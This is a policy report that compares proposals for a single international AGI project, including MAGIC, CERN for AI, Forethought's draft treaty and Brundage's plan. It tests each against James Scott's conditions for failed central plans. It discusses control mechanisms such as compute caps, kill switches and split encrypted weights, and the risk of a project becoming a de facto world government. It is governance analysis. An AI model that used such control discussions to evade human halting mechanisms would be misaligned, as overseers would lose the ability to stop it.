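# Proposals for a single international AGI project

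## What a single international AGI project is, and five questions to ask of it

A single international AGI project is a proposed institution through which several governments would jointly build artificial general intelligence, or control who may build it. No such institution exists. The proposals borrow from earlier international models: a physics laboratory, a plan for atomic energy and a satellite company. The boldest would allow only one organisation to build the most powerful AI.

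Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, uses a stricter definition, under which the AI must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. If a treaty sets a deadline that runs from the arrival of AGI, the stricter definition makes that deadline later.

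Developers produce an AI model through a training run, a long computation that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well on its data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a thief who takes them has taken nearly everything. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule bans a training run or requires permission for it. Forethought's draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 30,000 years to reach it, and 100,000 such chips running continuously would need about four months. Regulators like to measure compute because a run that size requires a very large building full of chips, which inspectors can look for. But compute doesn't measure how capable the resulting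 model is. As algorithms improve, a run below the threshold can produce a model that once required a run above it, so Forethought would let its project change the threshold.

As of October 2026, private companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI systems. Forethought names three of them that an international project might hire: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### The problem the proposals answer

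Companies or states that compete to reach AGI first have a reason to cut corners on safety, because every extra month of testing may let a rival take the lead. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policies against the risk of human extinction from AI, proposes a single worldwide project as the alternative to "a race between corporations". Forethought's version of the argument focuses on the intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. A developer with no close rival could slow down during one, and Forethought thinks even a few pauses of some months each could be hugely valuable.

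This argument is based on incentives. It is strongest if safety work mostly needs time, and weaker if that work mostly needs many groups trying different things. A monopolist that is free to pause may also choose not to.

The other worry is about what happens after someone builds AGI. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), if the intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Whoever ran it might then hold power that no court, army or electorate could check. If progress stayed gradual instead, rivals would catch up, and the first developer would be a very rich company with competitors.

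Reducing one of these dangers can worsen the other, since a single project ends the race but leaves only one project to seize. How good that tradeoff looks depends on the alternative. Forethought argues that an international project would constrain each country more than a project run by the US government alone, but would involve more bureaucracy and more people who could leak secrets. Compared with regulated private companies, it would reduce racing but concentrate power, and it may dampen innovation. A project led by the United Nations would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but Forethought considers it less feasible. Forethought tentatively prefers an international project and presents its own design as work in progress.

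### Four designs, and two meanings of "CERN for AI"

The proposals fall into four designs:

- An exclusive consortium, as in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), would be the only body in the world with permission to train models above a compute threshold.
- A shared laboratory, usually under the name "CERN for AI" after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, would give researchers from its member states common computers, money and staff.
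- An international agency would own the dangerous work or license others to do it, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946.
- A coalition company would take investment from governments, weight their votes by what they put in and hire firms to do the building, on the pattern of Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites.

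The precedent a writer chooses for an international AGI project implies a view of what kind of technology AGI would be. Writers usually choose CERN, a physics laboratory, or the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hadshar (2025) argues in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* that the satellite business Intelsat is a closer match, because AGI would be a general-purpose technology with mainly commercial uses.

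Whether a project is exclusive or pooled matters more than which historical precedent it follows. Members of an exclusive project ban everyone else from training AI above a set level, while members of a pooled project share money, computers and staff and leave outside developers free to work. People use "CERN for AI" for both. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reports many overlapping and competing descriptions of what such a body would do, and sorts them into five concepts.

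CERN is a precedent for a pooled project, but not for one that bars others from building their own. The MAGIC proposal, in its case for exclusivity, cites CERN's exclusive access to its own facilities. But CERN has no power to stop anybody else from building a collider, and the United States ran a rival machine, the Tevatron near Chicago, until 2011.

Forethought's plan describes an exclusive project, although its shares, dividends and invitations to private investors make it look like a pooled business. Members would agree to ban all frontier training runs (those that produce the most capable models) outside the project. The draft treaty is less strict. It would let a member train above 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the new model will not be able to automate AI research to any serious degree. Countries outside the project that train above that threshold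 without permission would lose all AI-related trade. An agency that owns all dangerous work is also exclusive, but one that grants licences lets several developers keep operating on its terms. Forethought observes that proposals for an international project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it.

### Scott's four conditions

An exclusive project is a central plan for a whole technology, and the best-known study of how central plans fail is *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by the political scientist James C. Scott. Scott asked why so many large schemes to improve human life in the twentieth century ended in calamity, and he found four conditions behind the worst of them:

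1. Administrative simplification: officials reduce a complicated place to the few features that they can record and manage.
2. High modernism, his name for strong confidence that experts can redesign a complex order from a central plan.
3. A state that is able and willing to impose the plan by force.
4. A society too weak to resist it.

The conditions cause harm when they occur together. In *Authoritarian High Modernism*, the book's third chapter, Scott combines the first two into one. He argues that the ideology provides the desire, the modern state provides the means, and a weakened society leaves few obstacles. He thinks utopian aims are not dangerous in themselves, but go wrong when rulers with no commitment to democracy or civil rights hold them, and brutally wrong when nobody can mount a determined resistance.

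Tanzania is one of his cases. Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government moved at least five million people into planned villages, where it intended to provide schools, clinics and modern farming. Officials preferred sites beside roads, which they could reach and supervise. Many of the sites were far from the fields whose soils and rains the farmers understood, and the plan made no use of that knowledge. The move hurt harvests, as did drought, and the country had to import huge amounts of food. The peasants could not stop the move by voting, and in some districts officials burned the old houses so that nobody would go back.

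Several writers have applied Scott's ideas to computing. Henry Farrell's *High Modernism made our world* lists essays that use them to discuss social media platforms, Elon Musk's management of Twitter and the structure of data. Farrell and Marion Fourcade also draw on Scott in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), which compares machine-learning systems with bureaucracies because both sort people and things into categories and act on the result. A brief search found no author who applies Scott's ideas to proposals for an international AGI project, so this report does so.

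Scott wrote about states that reshaped settled populations, whereas an AGI project would, at least at first, reorganise a few companies and their data centres. Some of his argument still applies. He complains that state planners replaced many sources of invention with "a single planning authority", and an exclusive project would do the same to AI research. A compute threshold is an administrative simplification in his sense, because it reduces the danger of a model to one number that an inspector can check. Scott's concern is with powerful institutions that change the ground to match their map, not with simplification itself, since every map must leave things out.

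His own examples also show the limits of the charge. The hall of fame of high modernists he imagines in the chapter includes David Lilienthal and Jean Monnet. Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American dam-building agency, and later led the panel whose 1946 report on atomic energy was the starting point for the Baruch Plan. Monnet planned the European Coal and Steel Community, which few people would call a calamity. It put two industries of six countries under one authority, but the member governments could take that authority to court, and the treaty expired after fifty years under its own terms. Central ambition with checks and an end date seems different from central ambition alone.

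So Scott offers a list of places to look for trouble in a single AGI project, but he doesn't prove that such a project would fail. Even a design that closely resembles his disasters might be better than an unchecked race, if the race is as dangerous as its critics believe.

### The five questions

Scott's conditions suggest five questions to ask of a proposal's text. The first condition, a body able to impose its plan, suggests asking who holds authority in that body and what it forbids outsiders to do. Expert confidence, and the simplified measures it relies on, suggest asking how much of the technical path the founders fix in advance. The weak society suggests asking what checks exist inside the project, and how members can leave or the arrangement can end.

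A good answer about authority specifies who votes, how much each vote weighs and which decisions need more than a simple majority. Forethought's proposal gives the United States 52% of the votes and requires a simple majority for most decisions and two-thirds for major ones. Readers can see that the United States would decide most things alone, and can object to it. A bad answer leaves authority with "humanity" or "the experts". *Taking control* promises democratic oversight, with innovation allowed once world leaders and AI experts have determined that it is safe and beneficial. This leaves open which leaders decide, and who prevails if the leaders and the experts disagree. The gap fits Scott's account of high modernists, who tend to treat politics as an obstacle to solutions that specialists have already found.

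The founders of an AGI project will know less about how to build AGI safely than its staff will know a few years later. The treaty should therefore set goals and tests, allow more than one technical method, and provide a way to correct its own measures, rather than specify a single laboratory, a single type of model or a permanent FLOP threshold. But if the project can raise a threshold to fit new knowledge, it can also raise it to suit itself, so the treaty should say who may change the threshold and by what majority.

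Restrictions on outsiders should be narrow, and outsiders should be able to tell in advance whether they would break them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* describes its monopoly both as covering research beyond "a defined capability level" and as covering training above a threshold of computing power. A laboratory can calculate how much computing power it will use before it trains a model, but it often learns what the model can do only afterwards. One of the notes in Forethought's series argues for restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encouraging others such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether this is technically feasible. The worst option is an undefined ban on "advanced AI", since it could grow to cover the independent researchers who might find the project's mistakes.

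Internal checks are meaningful when someone the project's leaders cannot dismiss can stop the work. Forethought would give the leadership of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. It would also split the encrypted weights among the founders, so that two-thirds of them must agree before anyone can decrypt the model. It proposes this second check only "if technically feasible", and a check that depends on unproven technology is weaker than the same check in working order. An advisory board that the director appoints is weaker still. For secrecy, *Taking control* proposes closed-off facilities, an isolated network and security clearances. These are sensible precautions against theft, but each also reduces the number of people who could notice an abuse and report it.

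A good agreement states how a member withdraws, what happens to its money, chips and share of the weights, and on what date the arrangement lapses unless the members renew it. Forethought's draft treaty describes itself as interim and calls for definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. An expert committee would rule, if necessary, on whether AGI had arrived, so the choice of committee matters as much as the date. Five years is also a long time under Forethought's own assumption that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. If that happened, the members would be renegotiating with the project after losing their bargaining power.

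## An exclusive consortium: the MAGIC proposal

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis set out the fully exclusive design in October 2023 in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Miotti, the corresponding author, was working at Conjecture, an AI company in London, at the time. The paper is a few pages long and describes the institution but does not draft its rules. Some of those rules appear in a policy paper and a draft treaty that Miotti published within weeks of it.

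### The case for a monopoly

Some proposals of the time relied on auditors to examine models after training. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis think that is too late, because an advanced system may improve rapidly during training. They point out that governments do not wait for someone to engineer a biological weapon before trying to control such weapons. Overseers would therefore have to monitor advanced AI constantly and have the power to abort a training run at any sign of a dangerous ability. They conclude that halting unchecked progress towards AGI "requires monopolization of development in a centralized facility", with a simultaneous moratorium on such work everywhere else.

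The paper gives no example of a model that turned dangerous halfway through training. Its evidence is that nobody understands how large models work internally, and that people discover some of their abilities only after release. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, who said that developers have to deploy a model to a million people before they discover some of its abilities. That remark also counts against a sealed laboratory, because without a million users, MAGIC's staff could monitor an entire training run and still miss an ability that appears only in outside use.

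Governments could maintain constant oversight without a single facility by posting inspectors in several companies and letting them stop any training run. But under a monopoly, no rival gains from each halt. A single site also gives thieves fewer places to steal from. The argument for exclusivity is therefore stronger when it rests on ending the race between developers than when it rests on the timing of tests. It holds only as long as the moratorium does, because one state that trains in secret brings the race back.

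### From the cap to the benefits

The ban would work through two compute thresholds. Developers above the lower one, the Frontier Threshold, would face closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits by their own governments. The law would prohibit training runs above the higher one, the Horizon Threshold, by default, and only MAGIC could carry them out. The paper suggests 10^24 FLOP for the Horizon Threshold but gives no figure for the Frontier Threshold.

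Member states would enforce the cap through cloud-computing companies, which rent out the data centres that most AI developers use. Each government would require the cloud companies in its territory to prevent any training run above the cap, and the members would verify one another's compliance. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs for business reasons. But these companies would often have a stake in the runs they had to prevent, because Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in developers that rent from them.

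Cloud rules also don't cover developers that buy their own chips. In 2023 almost anyone could buy Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip, and nobody tracked where the chips went. The authors were somewhat reassured by Lennart Heim, a compute researcher, who estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. But they expected that number to rise as chips became cheaper. Members would then set up a directory of chips and use export controls to keep chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

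The laboratory would be among the most secure facilities on Earth, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its sensitive computers would be air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. Scientists would pass background checks, accept monitoring of their private lives and work in separate compartments. They would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses that keep them out of similar projects after they leave. The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that such secrecy can work. This is a poor example, because MAGIC would have most reason to fear theft by a rival state, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945.

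Research at the site would follow a set order:

1. MAGIC would start from models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the time, and change their design until researchers could interpret them and put bounds on what they do. The target is a model as capable as existing ones and provably safe. Without that proof, MAGIC would stop building and wait for new evidence.
2. It would then build narrow systems for particular scientific tasks, on the pattern of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The authors mention a cure for cancer as a possible result.
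3. Only after that, and only if its systems seemed safe enough, would it move on to general-purpose AI.

How far MAGIC can go depends on what counts as proof of safety. The MAGIC paper admits that it lacks substantial empirical evidence for safer designs and speaks of "a theoretical possibility". One of its examples, Cognitive Emulation, which tries to build predictably limited systems by copying how people reason, was Conjecture's own research programme. *Taking control*, Miotti's policy paper, concedes that AI experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe. If nobody ever finds out, MAGIC will not get past its first stage, and the arrangement will amount to an indefinite ban, even though it includes a laboratory. If something less than proof is enough, somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough, and the MAGIC paper does not say who.

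Members would share what the laboratory produced. A scientific discovery costs almost nothing to copy, so MAGIC could give its early results to every member, and the authors count on this to attract countries that would otherwise have no part in AI development. Profits from general systems would be harder to share, because they would arise wherever members deployed the systems. The paper calls for distributing those profits equitably but proposes no formula.

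### What a cap of 10^24 FLOP meant in 2023

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, twenty times the proposed cap. OpenAI had released GPT-4 seven months before the MAGIC paper appeared, so the paper was proposing a cap below the existing frontier, with models of GPT-4's size reserved for MAGIC. *Taking control* describes the same cap as "around the size of ChatGPT", a loose comparison because ChatGPT's paying customers were already using GPT-4.

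The MAGIC paper proposes banning only training runs, so a company could presumably have kept selling a model it had already trained. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is stricter and would require each state to prohibit the development, deployment, possession and use of any system above the cap. If Epoch's estimate is right, the treaty would have made it illegal to use a product already on sale to the public.

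On the 100,000 chips imagined in the previous section, a training run would reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. Forethought's threshold is a thousand times higher than the cap. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, puts frontier training runs at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap.

The treaty's lower threshold, which Miotti sets at 10^21 FLOP, deserves more attention than the proposals give it. Anyone who develops or uses a system above it would have to show that they follow regulations such as security rules, risk assessments and outside audits. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would reach the threshold in twelve days. The rule would therefore cover university groups and small companies, which is hard to reconcile with the assurance in *Taking control* that most AI development would be unaffected. The treaty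 also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers do most of their training at 16 bits or fewer, so a lawyer could argue that most of a modern training run doesn't count.

A low cap has a reasonable defence. *Taking control* argues that AI already matched or exceeded people on some demanding tests (GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam), that several experts expected AGI within a few years, and that better algorithms keep making a given amount of compute more dangerous. If nobody knows how far away the dangerous level is, a cap at the current frontier leaves no safety margin. This is a good argument for some margin, but it doesn't show why the factor should be twenty rather than two or two hundred.

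### The limits the authors admit

Hausenloy and colleagues list limitations of each main feature of their plan. They accept that centralisation could be inefficient and limit innovation, and that safety research would probably advance faster if many groups pursued different approaches. This last limitation is the most damaging, because safety research is the consortium's purpose.

Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, which they note would make security and control harder. This is probably a better plan than the single site. The law would still end the commercial race by forbidding everyone else to train above the cap, but researchers in one laboratory could pursue an idea that another had rejected. It is unclear how independent the laboratories would be. If the consortium's leaders set every budget and can close any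 laboratory, scientists will soon learn which results the leaders want. The fallback also weakens the original argument for a monopoly, because if several sites can provide constant oversight, the work does not need to be confined to one.

The moratorium works better with more members, but each additional country with access to the research is another possible source of leaks. The proposal would therefore open the moratorium to many countries but admit few people to the most advanced research. Results would also be vetted before being shared with other researchers, including those from member states. The proposal's specific concern is a method that gets more ability out of a small model. Such a method would help MAGIC build safer systems, but if it leaked, someone could apply it to the largest models and make them far more powerful. The precaution makes sense, but it means that most members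 would give up their own frontier AI in return for benefits from a project they could not inspect.

The compute cap has its own weakness, which is that better algorithms erode it; the authors' answer is to lower the cap over time.

They set aside political feasibility and the legislation that a ban would need. They imagine the United States and a few other countries imposing moratoriums at home, which would lead to a treaty. They cite the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments had substitutes for those chemicals, however. The protocol is also a weak precedent for a monopoly, though a good one for a ban, because it did not give one organisation the sole right to keep making the chemicals.

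### What later versions added

A TIME article had made the idea public a month before the paper, calling for advanced AI development to move from private firms to "a new global, trusted institution". The article would make it illegal for anyone else to pursue AGI independently, so the ban would depend on a developer's aims rather than the size of its training runs. It compares pursuing AGI to work on lethal pathogens, which governments ban or confine to laboratories with very high biosafety levels. But there are many such laboratories, under many owners, so the comparison supports a licensing system at least as well as it supports a monopoly.

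*Taking control* would have MAGIC set and update both thresholds, and have regulators certified by MAGIC decide whether companies could train models between them. Those companies would have to show in advance that their systems were safe. Some of the suggested tests are concrete, such as evidence that defeating a model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000, but they are only illustrations. The paper also says that experts can't yet demonstrate safety, so a strict regulator might approve nothing.

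This arrangement gives MAGIC a conflict of interest, because it would decide where its own monopoly began and would take work away from outsiders each time it lowered the cap. *Taking control* also states the tradeoff backwards. It warns that AGI could emerge outside MAGIC if the threshold is too low, and that safe work would be delayed if it is too high. The paper must mean the reverse, but the same mistake would matter in a treaty.

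Its main addition on oversight is a "kill switch", a system that would let officials halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Regulators would practise using it, for instance by arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The drills described all involve companies and their computing suppliers, and the paper doesn't explain who could use the switch against MAGIC if MAGIC's leaders objected.

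The draft treaty and its ban would take effect 60 days after the second country ratified it, and the parties would then negotiate in good faith to create an agency for enforcement and research. Miotti does not explicitly exempt the agency from the ban, so it is unclear whether its scientists could train anything above the cap. States would report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto action against their own developers. The treaty would also ban AGI outright, defining it as AI with human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Given what *Taking control* says about GPT-4's exam results, a strict reader of that definition might conclude that AGI already existed in 2023.

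The treaty improves on the MAGIC paper by protecting whistleblowers who report unlawful or dangerous development to a government or a trusted international agency. But a MAGIC scientist who could be imprisoned for breaking a non-disclosure agreement would need to know whether the agreement or the whistleblower protection took precedence. The scientist would also be in a difficult position if the trusted agency was MAGIC itself.

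ControlAI, a non-profit that Miotti founded and leads, published a three-phase plan called *A Narrow Path* in 2024. First, new laws and institutions would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. International bodies would then keep that arrangement stable. Finally, scientists would work out how to build transformative AI under human control. The plan differs from the 2023 proposal in emphasis, since it puts two decades of prevention before building. Its joint laboratory is called GUARD. One reader of *A Narrow Path* considered it a variant of the Manhattan Project idea with "a ban on competitors". Another suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions, which would make it more like a company.

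Readers also questioned the scope of the plan's ban on AI improving other AI. The plan's defenders replied that the ban covers only "found systems", which a mathematical search produces, and not software that people write. One reader pointed out that this would still cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. The plan also calls for regulators independent of political decision-making, but the critique *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* doubts that they would be independent.

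Later proposals address the checks that MAGIC lacked. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, would allow very high-risk AI only in a joint international laboratory, and would divide authority among a council, a commission, an agency and a body for disputes. *AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), an article for the same think tank, would concentrate most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities under an international organisation, with decision-making modelled at first on the European Coal and Steel Community. Individual states would keep their own means of stopping dangerous work, from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. States could therefore stop the organisation, but each would judge for itself when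 a case is extreme, and a state that feared falling behind might judge badly.

Other proposals have kept the compute thresholds but moved away from the monopoly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023, including MAGIC, and recommends a treaty with a compute threshold and oversight by a network of national AI safety institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. Like MAGIC, it has one threshold for monitoring and another for prohibition. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would also restrict some research to keep technical advances from undermining the thresholds.

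Miotti's public argument has moved in the same direction. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (February 2026), he argues for a worldwide ban on AI that can outsmart and overpower humans. A joint project could still follow such a ban, but the argument for the ban no longer depends on one.

### MAGIC and the five questions

Neither the MAGIC paper nor *Taking control* contains a voting rule, so it is unclear whether the United States, a majority of members or the laboratory's director would prevail in a dispute. The draft treaty has the member states review the cap every year and makes the future agency responsible for adjusting it, but does not specify what majority either decision needs. Although the cap can change, the technical path is unusually fixed, with restrictions on today's training methods and a set order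 of research. Outsiders face a clear limit at 10^24 FLOP and, under the treaty, a much vaguer prohibition on AGI. Internal checks include drills, audits of companies and protection for whistleblowers, but no court and no outside board with power over MAGIC's leaders. The two papers have no withdrawal procedure and no end date. Miotti would let a state withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause but requires three months' notice. The ban has no expiry date, and the agency could lift it only with compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

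## A shared laboratory: CERN for AI

Governments that find a worldwide ban too drastic could instead build a laboratory together and leave everyone else free to compete with it. Twelve European states did this for particle physics when they founded CERN in the 1950s, and many writers now want an equivalent for AI. They mostly use the name "CERN for AI" but describe different laboratories, some of which would eventually absorb the companies that build AI today.

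### How CERN works

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a council of member states runs the laboratory. Each state has one vote and sends up to two delegates. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, one delegate represents the government and the other represents the country's scientists. A simple majority settles most questions. The council needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a budget, start a new programme or dismiss the director-general, and a unanimous vote to admit a new member. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

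CERN's members pay according to their national income, and only for the programmes they choose to join. A state that owes more than two years of contributions normally loses its vote. Together they pay somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year. Germany pays about a fifth of that but has one vote, like the smallest member. Large contributors can accept equal voting in particle physics, where a vote gives them little power over anything else, but they would be less likely to accept it in a project to build AGI.

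CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. An AI laboratory could not safely adopt the publication requirement for its most capable systems, because it would have to publish their model weights. The convention also specifies the machines CERN is to build and their energies, and lets the council add others. This approach suits accelerators, which stay useful for decades, better than AI chips, which last about four years on average.

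The treaty restricts only CERN. CERN must limit its research to high-energy particles and closely related work, and should try not to duplicate research in its members' own laboratories. Even inside CERN, rival detector teams check each other's results.

CERN was also slow to set up. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, counts almost four and a half years from the first proposal in December 1949 to full ratification. An AI treaty that took as long and came into force in October 2026 would have been first proposed in the spring of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

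### One name for several laboratories

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at a United Nations summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorts the proposals by purpose. A joint laboratory might provide computers for any large AI research project, train frontier models, work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine, or study how to understand and control AI systems.

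RAND sorts the proposals into five concepts and suggests comparing their value with Porter's five forces. Michael Porter, a Harvard economist, devised this model in 1979 to explain why some industries are more profitable than others. An analyst looks at how hard existing firms compete, how easily new ones can enter, whether customers have substitutes, and how much bargaining power suppliers and buyers have. RAND would use the answers to judge which concept might be worth most and what coordination and implementation problems its founders would have to overcome.

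Such an assessment would probably be discouraging for a laboratory that trains frontier models. It would compete with some of the richest companies in the world. It would have to buy chips from Nvidia, which has more customers than it can supply, and its own customers could easily switch to an American or Chinese model. A laboratory that only studied safety would have far less competition, because companies have little reason to produce benchmarks and auditing tools that their competitors can use for free. Its weakness would be supply, because the companies own the models it would need to study. Chatham House points out that the laboratory would depend on them for information unless the law required them to share it.

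By this analysis, the safety laboratory fills a gap, while the frontier laboratory enters a crowded market. But Porter's model is about commercial advantage, and a government may want its own frontier laboratory for security, whether or not it makes money.

### The European blueprint

The most detailed design is *Building CERN for AI*, which Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The proposed laboratory would develop general-purpose AI that hospitals and manufacturers could trust. Its founders should design it so that it could eventually advance the state of the art, though it would not have to match the best American models at first.

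Research would follow the model of ARPA, the American defence agency that created the forerunner of the internet. A programme director would propose an ambitious project and spend three months refining and defending it with independent experts. The director would then have five to seven years and wide freedom to award grants and choose partners. The laboratory would count as a success even if only about a tenth of its programmes met their goals. At least a quarter of its computing and staff budget would go to basic research on making AI understandable and reliable. Universities and companies across the member countries would do the open work, while in-house teams would do the sensitive work at a secure site.

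This handles ignorance better than MAGIC's fixed order of research, because the founders don't have to guess which method will succeed.

Politicians would hold the highest authority. Each member country would appoint one person to a Member Representative Board, with votes partly weighted by investment and a weighted supermajority for major decisions. The board would hire and, if necessary, replace the executive director, and would approve any large increase in the scale of a model and any major release. Two boards of outside experts would advise it:

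- The Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory's most strategic decisions and publish part of what it found. It would also draft a plan that tightens the laboratory's governance when AI reaches certain levels of capability.
- The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on which models to scale up and release, and would audit the laboratory's safety and security rules.

Neither board would be fully independent. The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write the rules it audits and share responsibility for enforcing them with the laboratory's own director of security. The Mission Alignment Board's governance plan needs the executive director's approval according to one passage of the blueprint, but another passage gives the governments the final decision. The founders should keep the second version, because a director shouldn't be able to veto new limits on their own power.

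Membership would have two tiers. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and see only lower-security work. The founders would be EU countries and their close partners in the European Economic Area, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would publish its models' weights at first. As models became more dangerous, it would license the weights to approved companies, and finally it would keep the riskiest models on its own computers and sell access to them, much as OpenAI does.

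Petropoulos and colleagues reject a treaty like CERN's as too slow. They recommend a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU research body that can take both public and private money. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides for such bodies. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after it was proposed, but it then had trouble hiring and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. Petropoulos and colleagues attribute this to unclear governance and to restrictive hiring rules that EuroHPC imposed on itself, both of which a new body could avoid. A body created under EU law would still depend on the EU institutions more than CERN does, which may matter to Britain and Canada.

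The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* compares the total to a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund. The centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* proposes a shareholder system that would pay member countries and companies dividends from commercial models. The laboratory would still have richer competitors, and Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. The blueprint argues that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with modest resources, had just shown that the richest developer doesn't always win. DeepSeek does show that efficiency matters, but richer companies can copy an efficient method and run it on more chips.

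The project is pooled, since outsiders could still train whatever models they liked. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar partnership of "bridge powers" and mentions both CERN and Airbus as precedents. Airbus may be the more accurate comparison. European governments created Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers, and it didn't slow the American companies down. A European laboratory would likewise add a competitor to the AI race. It would make the race safer only if others adopted its methods, or if customer demand for trustworthy models changed what its rivals sell.

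### What the European Commission has set up

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, promised in 2024 to propose "a European AI Research Council" that would pool resources as CERN does, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she said she had launched the idea. The Commission has since likened two initiatives to a CERN for AI. AI Gigafactories are a series of very large computing sites, and AI for Science is mostly a set of calls for research proposals under Horizon Europe.

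Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, argue that neither resembles CERN. They have a stake in the question because they lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that has campaigned for a real CERN for AI, but the differences they list are easy to check. CERN has stable funding for decades under a treaty, independence from the Commission and from industry, and one main site where scientists from every member country work together before returning home. The gigafactories are spread across Europe and have no common research programme.

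The Commission isn't entirely misusing the term "CERN for AI", because one of its recognised meanings is providing computers for other people's projects. The €20 billion fund it planned for the gigafactories is not far below the data-centre budget in the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, so Europe may pay for most of the hardware without getting the laboratory. The blueprint would not meet some of CAIRNE's criteria either, because it allows private funding and would give the Commission a possible tie-breaking seat on the governing board.

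### Brundage's version

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, described a far more ambitious project in late 2024 in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Companies and countries would pool their resources in one civilian effort, possibly spread over several sites, which would over time become the leading developer of advanced AI. The work would have four overlapping steps:

1. Build chips and data centres secure enough to stop even the most capable thieves.
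2. Combine safety research, let rival companies attack one another's models to find flaws, and agree on how much risk is acceptable.
3. Pool computers, engineers and secret methods to scale AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. Spread the benefits around the world, mostly through weaker versions of the AI.

Brundage gives two practical reasons for merging. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher each now work for one company, which may not be the one with the most dangerous model. A project far ahead of everyone else could also take its time when safety required it.

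He lists the choices any such plan must make, including the project's goals, its members, its legal status, how it makes decisions, whether it starts from scratch or builds on existing companies, and how far it replaces them. He answers some of these, proposing that the United States lead, with early roles for its closest intelligence allies and for the countries that make chips and chip-making equipment. He doesn't specify the commercial terms and is unsure about military uses. He also leaves China's role open, although he thinks it should be settled soon. He doesn't say whether the project would be exclusive, meaning that competing with it would be illegal.

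He suggests starting with small matching contributions. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would raise its share to 3%, and so on. No company would have to take a large risk at any one time.

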